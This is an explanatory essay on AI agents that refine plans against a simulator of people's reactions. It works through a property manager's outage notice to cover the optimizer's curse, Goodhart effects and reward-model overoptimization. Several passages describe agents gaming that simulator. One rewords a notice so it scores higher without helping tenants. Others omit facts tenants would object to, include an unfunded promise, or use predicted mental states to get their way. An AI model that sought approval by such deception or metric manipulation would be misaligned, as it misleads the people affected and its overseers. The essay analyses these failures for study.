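# Optimizing a plan against the agent's own simulator of people's reactions

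## How an agent revises a plan against simulated reactions

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, booking services and spending money. Many of these actions affect people, who may object. Language models can predict objections because they have learned from a great deal of text in which people react to things. So before taking an action, an agent can describe it to a model, ask how the people affected would respond, and change the action if the predicted response is bad.

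A reaction simulator is the model that predicts how people will respond to a plan, and it is often the agent's own language model under another prompt. Predicted approval is the simulator's score or verdict on the plan. Actual approval is how the real people respond after the agent carries the plan out. An agent that revises until predicted approval is high will tend to arrive at plans people like, but also at plans the simulator overrates, because an error in a plan's favour raises the score just as a real improvement does.

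### The loop and its three versions

Suppose a property manager's agent must tell 200 tenants that their building will have no hot water for two days. The agent drafts a notice with the dates, the reason and an apology. It gives the simulator the draft, along with details of who lives in the building, how much warning they will get and how the last outage went. The simulator responds as one or more tenants, perhaps a parent with a baby and a nurse who works nights. Each simulated tenant gives a short reply and either accepts or objects, and predicted approval is the share who accept. The first draft gets 60%. The agent adds an offer of free showers at a nearby gym, resubmits, and gets 75%. It keeps revising until the score reaches a threshold (say 90%) or the budget runs out (say ten drafts).

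An agent can revise the plan itself or only its description. If the plan is to shut off a building's hot water for two days, offering gym showers makes those days easier for the tenants, while replacing "no hot water" with "a brief interruption to the hot water service" doesn't help them. Either edit can raise the score because the simulator reads a text description of the plan.

Agents that work with software tools already run loops of this kind. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent revises a sequence of tool calls against simulated results until it has a viable plan or meets a termination criterion. The agent often discovers a bad prediction about a tool at the first real call and can try again. But the notice goes to all 200 tenants at once, so the agent would discover a bad prediction about their reactions only after it had sent the notice to everyone.

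The loop has three versions, which differ in how much the simulator's output shapes the next draft. In the simplest, the agent writes a new draft each time and learns only whether it passed. Failed drafts don't inform later ones, so this is repeated sampling. If each draft independently passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n drafts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 20% and ten drafts, the agent has an 89% chance of getting at least one it can send.

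In best-of-K selection, the agent writes K drafts, scores each by predicted approval instead of accepting or rejecting it, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no threshold, so the agent always selects a draft, even when all of them are poor.

In the third version, the simulator also writes out its objections, and the agent edits the draft to meet them. If the simulated nurse complains that the notice gives no hours, the agent adds them. Each round moves the text towards whatever the simulator responds to, so this is the most directed of the three searches. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (2026) applies this method to video. Language models play different segments of an audience, and their comments guide the next cut. The paper concludes that automatic feedback works for local and technical faults, and works best when the human creator decides which comments to act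 on.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators for agents, similarly distinguishes simulators that supply possible futures for an agent to choose among from verifiers that screen or rewrite an action it has already proposed. Real systems mix the two. For example, an agent might draft ten notices, keep the best, and then revise it to address the simulated objections.

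### Choosing messages with simulated audiences

Liu, Yen and colleagues tested best-of-K selection on messages in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023), and then asked people what they thought of the results. Their method, Explore-Generate-Simulate, starts from a situation and a goal, such as an airline that wants to limit public anger after a crash. GPT-4 first writes three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox piece. These four pieces, used singly and in pairs, make ten sets of advice. GPT-4 writes three messages from each set, so K is 30. It then lists the audiences that matter for the goal, writes a profile of each, and gives each a weight.

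The simulated audiences compare messages in pairs, because models often give close candidates the same rating. Thirty messages make 435 pairs, and each audience judges every pair three times. The method selects the message

c* = argmax over c of Σ_{c′ ≠ c} Σ_a w_a · compare(a, c, c′),

where w_a is the weight of audience a, and compare is 1 if that audience prefers c, ½ for a tie and 0 if it prefers c′. Predicted approval here is purely relative. It ranks the thirty messages against one another and cannot tell the sender whether the winner is any good.

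*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) connects the design to how people imagine a listener's reaction before choosing what to say.

To test whether the simulation helped, the researchers had 652 people in the UK rate the messages from 0 to 10 for their effect on the sender's goal, with 5 as neutral. The 2025 conference version, *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Large Language Models*, reports that the chosen messages averaged 6.42 over eight scenarios, compared with 5.60 for messages GPT-4 wrote directly and 5.88 for those it wrote after reasoning step by step.

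That comparison overstates the simulator's effect because it includes some of the effect of the advice, which had already made the drafts more varied. A better test of the simulator compares the chosen message with the average of the thirty candidates. The table gives both comparisons, along with the share of pairs on which simulated audiences and human raters agreed.

| Scenario | Agreement on pairs | Average of the 30 messages | Chosen message |
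|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 0.63 | 6.03 | 7.95 |
| Product launch | 0.67 | 6.03 | 7.05 |
| Bargaining | 0.53 | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| Barista seeking a tip | 0.64 | 4.08 | 5.40 |
| Sharing secrets | 0.78 | 5.36 | 5.55 |
| Dating app | 0.41 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| White lie on a date | 0.43 | 6.75 | 6.70 |
| Marriage argument | 0.65 | 6.18 | 7.80 |

Selection added about 0.7 points on average. It did slightly worse than a random pick in three scenarios, and those are the three where agreement was lowest. But agreement is a poor guide to the size of the gain. The simulator did best on pairs in the secrets scenario and gained only 0.19 there, while in the plane-crash scenario it agreed with people less often and gained almost two points. Best-of-K sends one message, so what counts is whether the simulator is right about the message at the top of its ranking. (Only about twenty people rated each message,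 so the result for any single scenario is loose.)

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared simulated reactions with old headline experiments from the website Upworthy, which showed rival headlines to its readers and counted clicks. The study kept 190 experiments with a clear winner. Two language models scored every headline, once as a panel of ten demographic personas and once as a single generic reader, with the same number of scores for each. The panel picked the winning headline 39% of the time with one model and 42% with the other, while the generic reader picked it 55% and 62% of the time. Clicks show interest more than approval, and the study tested only one of many possible panels. Still, a property manager should not assume that simulating a nurse and a young parent will predict tenants' reactions better than simulating "a tenant".

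### Predicted, actual and informed approval

The bargaining scenario shows how predicted approval can come apart from actual approval. A customer wants a discount on a vase, and GPT-4's unorthodox advice was to offer the artisan some promotion on social media in exchange. The simulated audience thought well of this, and the advice ended up in the winning message. People did not. They gave messages that used the advice an average of 5.56, against 6.20 for the rest. When Liu and colleagues removed the advice and ran the selection again, the rating of the chosen message rose from 5.85 to 6.60. The offer of promotion was a blind spot, meaning a kind of plan whose reception the simulator predicts too favourably. (The raters were judging a described scene, so their scores stand in for the reaction of a real artisan.)

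Actual approval can mislead too. Suppose the contractor offered to finish the tenants' boiler in one day for a higher fee, and the manager declined. The notice states that the work takes two days. The simulator predicts that 90% of tenants will accept this, and 90% do, but many of them would have objected had they known about the one-day option. Informed approval, the approval people would give if they understood the plan and its consequences, is therefore well below both predicted and actual approval. A more accurate reaction simulator would not close this gap, and could even make things worse by helping the agent predict more exactly which omissions tenants will fail to notice. In their conference version, Liu and colleagues raise a related worry that selection may favour messages that seem to work because they deceive or manipulate.

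An agent can get closer to informed approval by asking for it later. *RLHS* (2025) does this for chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper may like a recommendation but be much less happy with the product, so the method has a real or simulated user buy the item, find out whether it meets their needs, and only then rate the advice. The manager's agent could likewise ask its simulated tenants for a verdict on the morning after the second cold day, but their approval would be informed only if the agent included the contractor's offer in the prompt.

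### Foresee and Act

*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most compact published version of the loop for social situations, a single-round method called Foresee and Act. The agent first samples a candidate action. A second language model, the social world model, then predicts the next state of the interaction: what each party observes, what they think or feel, and what they might do. The agent receives the history, its intended action and the predicted mental states, and writes a refined action, which it takes without scoring it or checking it against a threshold.

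For the hot-water notice, the simulator might predict that the nurse will read it after a night shift, conclude that the manager held the news back, and plan to call the city. The agent would then revise the notice to explain when the manager learned of the fault.

The researchers tried this on 100 simulated conversations from SOTOPIA-hard, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk and an evaluator scores from 0 to 10 how far each reached its goal. Goal scores rose by up to 18%, though they stayed flat or fell for some pairings of agent and world model. The better agent was not a better predictor. GPT-4.1 scored much higher than Llama 4 when each acted without predictions (6.04 against 4.52), but scores were nearly equal when the two models supplied the predictions (6.34 with GPT-4.1 and 6.36 with Llama 4).

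These gains do not show that people would approve of the revised actions. The partner in every conversation was GPT-4o, so the experiment included no human reactions. The baseline agent had no social world model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having a second attempt at the action. The refinement prompt instructs the agent to use the predicted mental states to reach its own goal. The gain was larger in competitive scenarios than in cooperative ones, as one would expect if the agent was using the predictions to get its way. Zhou and colleagues simulated only one step, partly to limit the build-up of errors, and they warn that agents may overfit to artifacts in longer simulations.

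### How well agents use foresight

An agent with a good simulator can still use it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) let nine vision-language models simulate an action before taking it, in four interactive tasks such as pushing boxes around a grid or handling objects with a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the task environment, so its predictions were accurate. Average success still fell for six of the nine models, by as much as eight percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick. The two GPT-5 models gained a point or two. When the researchers required simulation, average performance fell on every task.

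Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 never called it on a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator. Other models called it constantly but learned little, and runs with more simulation calls tended to end worse, often because the agent kept re-planning without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, which can make them more confident in a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several options and comparing the outcomes. For the manager's agent, that would mean testing a notice that offers gym showers against one that offers a rent credit, instead of refining whichever it thought of first.

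The tasks were physical and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer evidence is more favorable. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent play Freeciv, an open-source strategy game with several rival civilizations, and gave it forecasts and advice from either its own model or a different one, Kimi K3. The agent's average score improved in both cases. A more controlled test compared advised plans with plans the agent had reviewed by itself, to separate the effect of advice from that of a second look. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score by 1.40 points and advice from Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66. Advice from the agent's own model raised it by only 0.19.

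On the same benchmark, most models predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but nearly all of them predicted its size less accurately than a forecast of no effect would have. They also moved their forecasts about as much for placebo changes, which had almost no effect in the game, as for real ones. This matters for any loop built on small edits, because if reaction simulators behave the same way, the forecast for the agent's notice could rise from 75% to 85% after an edit that no tenant would pick up on.

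Such forecasts are hard mainly because they depend on other players' choices. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models on the board game Diplomacy, where seven players move at once and a rules engine can check what any plan would have achieved. The models predicted far better when given everyone's moves. When given only the agent's own move, the only one available when an agent has to decide, they overestimated how well its plans would succeed.

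## Why the chosen plan's predicted approval is too high

An agent that sends the draft with the highest predicted approval should expect a worse reception than the simulator predicted. This is true even if the simulator is right on average, because the top score usually includes some error in the draft's favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the argument applies to any choice among noisy scores.

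### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the property manager's agent writes 16 versions of the hot-water notice. The predicted approval of each draft is

S = A + E,

where A is its actual approval and E is the simulator's error. Assume that E averages zero and is independent of A, so the simulator overrates bad notices no more often than good ones. Assume also that A and E each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, and measure both from the average draft, which therefore has A = 0.

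A and E are independent, so their variances add, and S has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the highest-scoring of the 16 drafts has an average predicted gain of 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50, over the average draft. A and E contribute equally to the spread of S, so on average half of that gain, 1.25, is actual. The other 1.25 is the overstatement, which is the chosen plan's predicted approval minus its actual approval.

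To put this in percentages, let 60% of tenants accept an average draft, and let one standard deviation be 5 points for both A and E. The agent would then choose a notice with a predicted approval of about 72%, and about 66% of tenants would accept it. The manager is disappointed, but the tenants still get a better notice than a random pick would have given them. Under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected approval, so the optimizer's curse by itself causes disappointment and no harm. (Actual approval can fall as an agent keeps searching, but that takes errors of another kind.)

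If A has standard deviation σ_A, E has standard deviation σ_E, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, then

actual gain = κσ_A² / √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

overstatement = κσ_E² / √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

Generating more drafts raises the actual gain and the overstatement by the same factor. With both variances equal to 1, the gain and the overstatement are each 0.73 for 4 drafts, 1.25 for 16 and 1.44 for 30. A less accurate simulator increases the overstatement and reduces the gain. If σ_E doubles to 2, the draft chosen from 16 has an actual gain of about 0.8 and an overstatement of about 3.2.

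The same happens if the drafts are too alike. Sixteen notices that differ only in wording have nearly the same actual approval, so the winner's lead in predicted approval is nearly all error. If three options have exactly the same value, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When the options are one standard deviation apart, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but that estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this last figure from the original paper's 0.22 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

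The result doesn't depend on bell curves or on independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the draft the agent chooses and b the draft the tenants would actually like best. Then

S_c − A_c ≥ S_c − A_b ≥ S_b − A_b.

The first step holds because no draft has higher actual approval than b, and the second because no draft has a higher score than c. The scores don't affect which draft is b, so if the simulator is unbiased on every draft, the right-hand side averages zero. The overstatement on the left must then average zero or more.

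Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior estimate of how good such plans usually are. In the example, the agent would halve the predicted gain and forecast 66% instead of 72%. This corrects the forecast without changing the choice, as long as the simulator is equally reliable on every draft. If its reliability varies, the choice can change too. Suppose one notice offers a rent credit and scores 10 points above average, and the simulator's errors on such offers have the usual standard deviation of 5 points. Another offers a lottery for hotel rooms and scores 12 points above average, but the simulator's errors on unusual offers have a standard deviation of 10. The agent should expect a gain of 5 points from the rent credit and only 2.4 from the lottery. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these distributions. An agent could estimate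 them from past plans, but only if it has a record of how people received those plans.

### When the simulator only accepts or rejects

The overstatement takes a different form when the agent keeps writing drafts until one passes the simulator. Suppose the tenants would accept 10% of the agent's drafts, and the simulator passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 drafts, it passes 9 of the 10 that the tenants would accept and 9 of the 90 that they would reject. The tenants would therefore reject half of the drafts it passes, even though it classifies 90% of all drafts correctly.

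Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If each draft is both good and approved with probability a, and approved at all with probability s, the chance of ending up with a good draft after at most n attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor is the share of approved drafts that are good, and the second is the chance that the simulator approves at least one draft. Here a is 0.09 and s is 0.18, so the first factor is 0.5. With ten attempts, the agent sends a good notice 43% of the time, a bad one 43% of the time, and nothing 14% of the time. More attempts bring the chance of a good notice closer to 50% but never above it.

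If the agent writes each draft afresh, a draft that passes after nine rejections is as likely to be good as one that passes first time. To raise the share of approved drafts that are good, the agent needs a stricter simulator or better drafts. If half of its drafts were good, 90% of the approved ones would be. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that draft quality matters in the same way for computer code. They had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and then ran more thorough tests. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, those by weaker models failed the thorough ones more often, and no number of extra attempts could make up for that.

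The problem is worse if no good draft exists. Perhaps the tenants would object to any two-day outage in January, however the manager worded it. The simulator still approves 10% of bad drafts, so the agent has a 65% chance of getting at least one false approval within ten drafts and a 96% chance within thirty.

An agent usually can't tell whether a good draft exists, but a long run of rejections makes it more likely that none does. If the agent initially sees a 20% chance that no good draft exists, a first draft that passes has a 44% chance of being good, while a draft that passes after twenty rejections has a 26% chance. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in coding tasks, where the share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Each attempt was independent, but the models solved the easy tasks early, and a passing program was more likely to be wrong on the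 hard tasks that remained. This is one reason to limit the number of drafts.

### Errors common to all drafts

So far each draft has had its own error. But if the manager raised the rent last week and the agent doesn't know, the simulator might overrate every notice by 20 points because it doesn't account for how annoyed the tenants already are.

Adding 20 points to every score doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-K selection would still choose the same notice. Iyengar makes a similar point about choosing how to spend a computing budget, where an error that affects every option equally does not affect the choice. But the error matters when the agent uses a fixed threshold. An agent that sends any notice scoring at least 90% will send one that scores 92% when only 72% of tenants would accept it. The error also matters when the agent compares its best notice with an option the error doesn't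 affect, such as leaving the decision to the manager.

Errors shared by all the options weaken the optimizer's curse if they are as often negative as positive. An example from Smith and Winkler, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the analyst will then pick an option with an estimate that is too high. If the two errors are always the same, the chance is 50%, and the analyst's forecast is right on average. But a simulator's shared errors may be mostly in one direction. The language models that overestimated their own plans in Diplomacy had this kind of error, which would add to the overstatement that selection produces.

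### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the overstatement in a loop whose results they could check. A language model starts with a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model sees the current instruction and four mistakes it made, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a small set of selection questions, which stays the same for all 20 rounds, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one.

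The loop repeats best-of-K selection many times, with K = 4. The score on the selection questions stands in for predicted approval, and accuracy on 600 other questions stands in for actual approval. The study involves no human reactions, and every question has a definite answer, so it tests the selection effect but not the simulation of people.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs. They used two small Qwen2.5 models and three tasks, which were classifying questions by type (TREC), identifying what a bank customer wants (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). They ran each setting eight times for each size of selection set. The table gives the averages for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. Actual gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on the 600 held-out questions.

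| Model and task | Actual gain, 16 questions | Overstatement, 16 questions | Actual gain, 256 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This drop in the error was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Larger sets led to better instructions on TREC but not on the other two tasks. The TREC loops with 16 questions fit the derivation well, because their final scores were far too high even though the real improvement was also large.

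The Banking77 loops made no real improvement, although their scores on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points. The optimizer's curse still leaves the chosen candidate with a gain over the average one, but the average one may be worse than what the agent already has. When Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out questions in separate runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round beat the instruction they were meant to replace. A manager whose first notice is already good could likewise end up with a worse one that scores higher.

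The size of the effect roughly matched the theory. For rewrites accepted in the first round, before the 16 questions had been reused, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted 9.0, though it was off by several points in individual settings. The problem also appeared in GEPA, an existing tool that searches for better prompts. When Hu and Tang started it from an already good prompt and gave it 16 validation questions, its validation scores implied a gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

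Stricter acceptance rules did not help. One rule chose a rewrite using half of the questions and kept it only if it also scored higher on the other half. Another corrected each score using results from earlier pilot runs, much as Smith and Winkler recommend. With 16 questions, these two rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, differences small enough to be due to chance. A third rule required a statistically significant improvement, so it rejected nearly every rewrite and lost 7 and 12 points of real gain on the two TREC settings.

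This is surprising, because the pilot-based correction did beat greedy acceptance when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. They suggest that reusing the questions already makes greedy acceptance cautious, because the current instruction won partly by luck on those 16 questions and a new version has to beat that lucky score. The measured gains from later accepted rewrites were too high by about half as much as the fresh-question model predicts, which fits this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

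A separate check did remove the average bias in the reported gain, which had been 10.8 points with 16 selection questions. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, which took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, roughly the size of a typical gain. A manager could trust such a check to show that the loop's reports are inflated overall, but not to show whether a particular revision helped.

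### Writing predictions down

In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) had an agent learn from errors in its own predictions. A coding agent repeatedly edits the program around a fixed language model so that the model can solve more tasks. Before each test, the agent writes down which tasks the edit should help and by how much. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the results and revises a document of beliefs about how the model and the tasks respond to edits. Each belief has a confidence level and a list of evidence for and against it.

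In one run, the agent predicted that the model would do better on long tasks if it answered from a summary of the evidence. This change fixed five tasks but broke four others, because the summary replaced correct answers. The agent then limited the summary to cases with no usable answer, which fixed five more tasks and broke none.

On all five benchmarks, programs from agents that kept the document scored 2 to 15 points higher on held-out tasks than programs from agents that didn't. Every chosen program still showed the optimizer's curse, scoring lower on held-out tasks than on the training tasks used to select it. Some of that gap comes from differences in difficulty between the two sets, so gains over the starting program are a fairer comparison. With the document, the gain on the AppWorld benchmark was 33 points on training tasks and 10 on held-out ones. Training gains were larger than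 held-out gains on every benchmark except GAIA.

The agent's predictions were also far too optimistic. In the two runs where Chen and colleagues checked, the agent predicted a net improvement in all 60 rounds, yet at most about 40% of question types improved in a typical round. They ask the agent for an improvement every time, so some of this optimism is built into the method. An agent revising a notice is in much the same position, because it makes each edit expecting it to help.

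The document did contain useful information. A fresh model that had not made the edits predicted which question types they would improve. Its picks were right 54% of the time with the document, 44% without it, and 46% with a falsified copy. These edits came from only four runs. A manager's agent could keep a similar record of predicted and actual approval, which would supply the distributions that Smith and Winkler's correction needs. It would learn slowly, though, because it gets only one outcome for each notice it sends, while the coding agent gets results on dozens of tasks in every round.

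### What more simulated tenants can and cannot fix

The errors in Hu and Tang's loops come from sampling. An instruction's score on 16 questions differs from its score on all possible questions, and the difference shrinks with more questions. A reaction simulator has sampling noise too. If each simulated tenant has a 60% chance of accepting a draft, the share who accept in a group of ten has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across runs.

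But a simulator can also make systematic errors, which simulating more tenants would not correct. The simulated audience in Liu and colleagues' bargaining scenario liked the offer of social media promotion, and adding more copies of that audience would have given the same result. The next table adds systematic error to sampling noise for the best of 16 notices. It keeps the earlier figures of 60% for average actual approval and 5 points for the standard deviations of both actual approval and systematic error, and it treats the simulated replies as independent.

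| Simulated tenants per draft | Predicted approval of the chosen notice | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 63% |
| 100 | 75% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 66% |

With ten simulated tenants, the agent reaches a 90% threshold almost entirely by luck. Using a hundred removes most of the overstatement and produces a slightly better notice. Adding more tenants beyond that changes the results very little, and the remaining 6 points of overstatement are all systematic error.

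A new set of simulated tenants has the same limit. Hu and Tang's 64 unused questions removed the average bias because they came from the same pool as the questions that defined success. New simulated tenants still come from the agent's simulator, while success depends on real tenants. If the agent chose its notice with 1,000 simulated tenants and rescored it with 1,000 new ones, predicted approval would fall from 73% to 72%, but actual approval would still be 66%. To find the remaining 6 points of error, the agent needs reactions from real tenants or an evaluator that makes different mistakes.

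Asking other models to judge the plan may not be enough to correct the prediction. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were each approved by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments can even make approved answers less likely to be right, if it increases approvals of wrong answers by a larger factor than approvals of right ones.

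Systematic errors also persist from one set of questions to the next, whereas a rewrite that scored well by luck would have to be lucky again. If the simulator overrates an offer on one set, it will overrate it on the next, so an agent that edits in response to the simulator can find such an offer, keep it, and add others like it. Later drafts would then tend to have larger errors than early ones, and the derivation above would no longer apply, because it draws every error from the same distribution. The derivation also assumes that errors are as widely spread among good plans as among bad ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that when the scores of wrong answers vary much more than those of right ones, choosing from more candidates can make the chosen answer worse.

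## When further revision makes the real result worse

With the optimizer's curse alone, an agent would still gain by writing more drafts, though less than its simulator predicts. Overoptimization is worse because predicted approval keeps rising while actual approval falls, so the tenants would have got a better notice if the agent had stopped sooner. Both are examples of the Goodhart effect, in which optimizing a measure weakens its link to the goal. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control.

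### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the effect. All four can occur in the search for a hot-water notice, several of them at once.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. If the real tenants would like two notices equally well, the agent sends whichever one the simulated tenants happened to rate higher.

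Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a range where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it used to. One cause is that the simulator relies on a pattern that was only roughly right. Suppose tenants usually respond better to notices with an apology, and the simulator therefore predicts higher approval for every apology added. The agent writes a notice with six apologies, and the tenants find it insincere. Another cause is a real change in how people respond. Tenants might welcome a rent credit of $20 or $50, but a free month in exchange for two cold days could make them suspect a worse problem with the building.

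Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the relation between measure and goal. Managers who consult the tenants' association before a repair may often thank it in the notice, and tenants may be more likely to accept those notices because of the consultation. A simulator that has learned to associate thanks with approval will then give a notice a higher score when the agent adds thanks, even if the agent consulted no one. In the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone changes only the measure, as when a teacher alters grades. An agent does this when it replaces "no hot water" with "a brief interruption to the hot water service".

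Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A contractor who knows the manager's agent screens proposals with a language model could fill a proposal for a two-day job with phrases that such models favour. The manager could also create the problem by paying a bonus for high predicted approval, which gives the contractor a reason to improve the proposal's wording instead of the work on the boiler.

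Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they can arise when an agent writes separate drafts and picks one. Causal effects need an intervention, such as an edit made to raise a draft's score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a rough order in which the forms appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. An agent that has corrected its forecasts for the optimizer's curse can therefore still run into the other three when it searches harder. *Embedded Agency* also argues that adversarial effects need no outside opponent, because a search through enough plans is bound to find some that work as a deliberate attack on the evaluator would.

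### Why rare, large errors matter most

If a draft scores far higher than any notice the agent has written before, either the notice is exceptionally good or the simulator has made an exceptionally large error. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the distributions of notice quality and simulator error, meaning how quickly the probability shrinks as values become more extreme. A normal distribution has light tails, so an error of five standard deviations almost never occurs. A power law has heavy tails, because doubling the size of an error only divides its probability by a constant.

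El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze what happens when someone keeps only the options that score highest on a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected value rises and then levels off. With the same limited goal and a power-law error, the expected value rises, then falls to what a random pick would give, because extreme scores then reflect only the error. Heavy-tailed errors don't cause this fall if the goal has an even heavier tail, since the highest scores then come mostly from exceptionally good options.

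A high correlation between the measure and the goal offers little protection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for thick-tailed errors, if the correlation is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options may do harm. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

An invented example shows how this could happen to the property manager. As before, actual approval averages 60% across drafts, and both actual approval and the simulator's error have a standard deviation of 5 points. But now one draft in 200 contains a vague promise that "all residents will be compensated". The simulator predicts 95% approval for these drafts, but only 40% of tenants would accept them, because the promise has no funding.

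| Drafts | Chance that the agent sends the empty promise | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 68% | 63% |
| 16 | 8% | 74% | 64% |
| 64 | 27% | 82% | 61% |
| 256 | 72% | 91% | 48% |

Predicted approval rises in every row, while actual approval peaks at around 16 drafts. Testing the simulator on ordinary drafts would probably not reveal the danger, since a random set of 50 drafts has a 78% chance of containing no empty promise at all. (Approval cannot exceed 100%, so results about unlimited tails apply to it only loosely. What matters is whether the simulator's rare errors are larger than the lead that a really good notice can build up.)

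If the tenants liked the notices with empty promises as much as the average draft, actual approval would fall back only to 60%. It falls below 60% because the simulator makes its largest errors on notices that tenants especially dislike. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this kind of dependence between the error and the goal in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They call the effect benign if the measure becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal sinks to its minimum.

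When the goal and the error are both normal, have variances a and b, and have covariance c, options that score above a high threshold m have an expected goal of about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

If the goal varies more than the error, as Majka and El-Mhamdi assume, higher predicted approval always goes with higher actual approval on average, and the effect is benign. Without that assumption, the relationship can reverse. Suppose actual approval has a standard deviation of 5 points, the simulator's error has one of 10, and their correlation is −0.8. The simulator then overrates bad notices so much that it tends to score them above good ones, and each extra point of predicted approval comes with a third of a point less actual approval on average. But a manager could discover this problem with a simple test, because the simulator tends to rank even ordinary drafts the wrong way round. The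 empty promise is more dangerous because the simulator ranks nearly all other drafts sensibly, so such a test could miss the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and strong selection drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. The harm from selection therefore depends on which plans the simulator makes its large errors on, as well as on how heavy the tail is.

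El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a large failure of this kind in a toy simulation of a recommendation algorithm. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards what they had already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured value, about 61,100, had an actual value of 986, while the best version had an actual value of about 56,500. This could matter for messages too, because tenants who discover that one notice misled them may read the next one differently.

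### Scaling laws for reward models

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from reward models. A reward model scores a response by predicting how much people would prefer it to other responses. Developers train it on comparisons between pairs of responses, then use its scores to improve a chatbot.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a chatbot's responses against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved. The proxy score corresponds to the approval that an agent's simulator predicts, and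 the gold score corresponds to people's actual approval.

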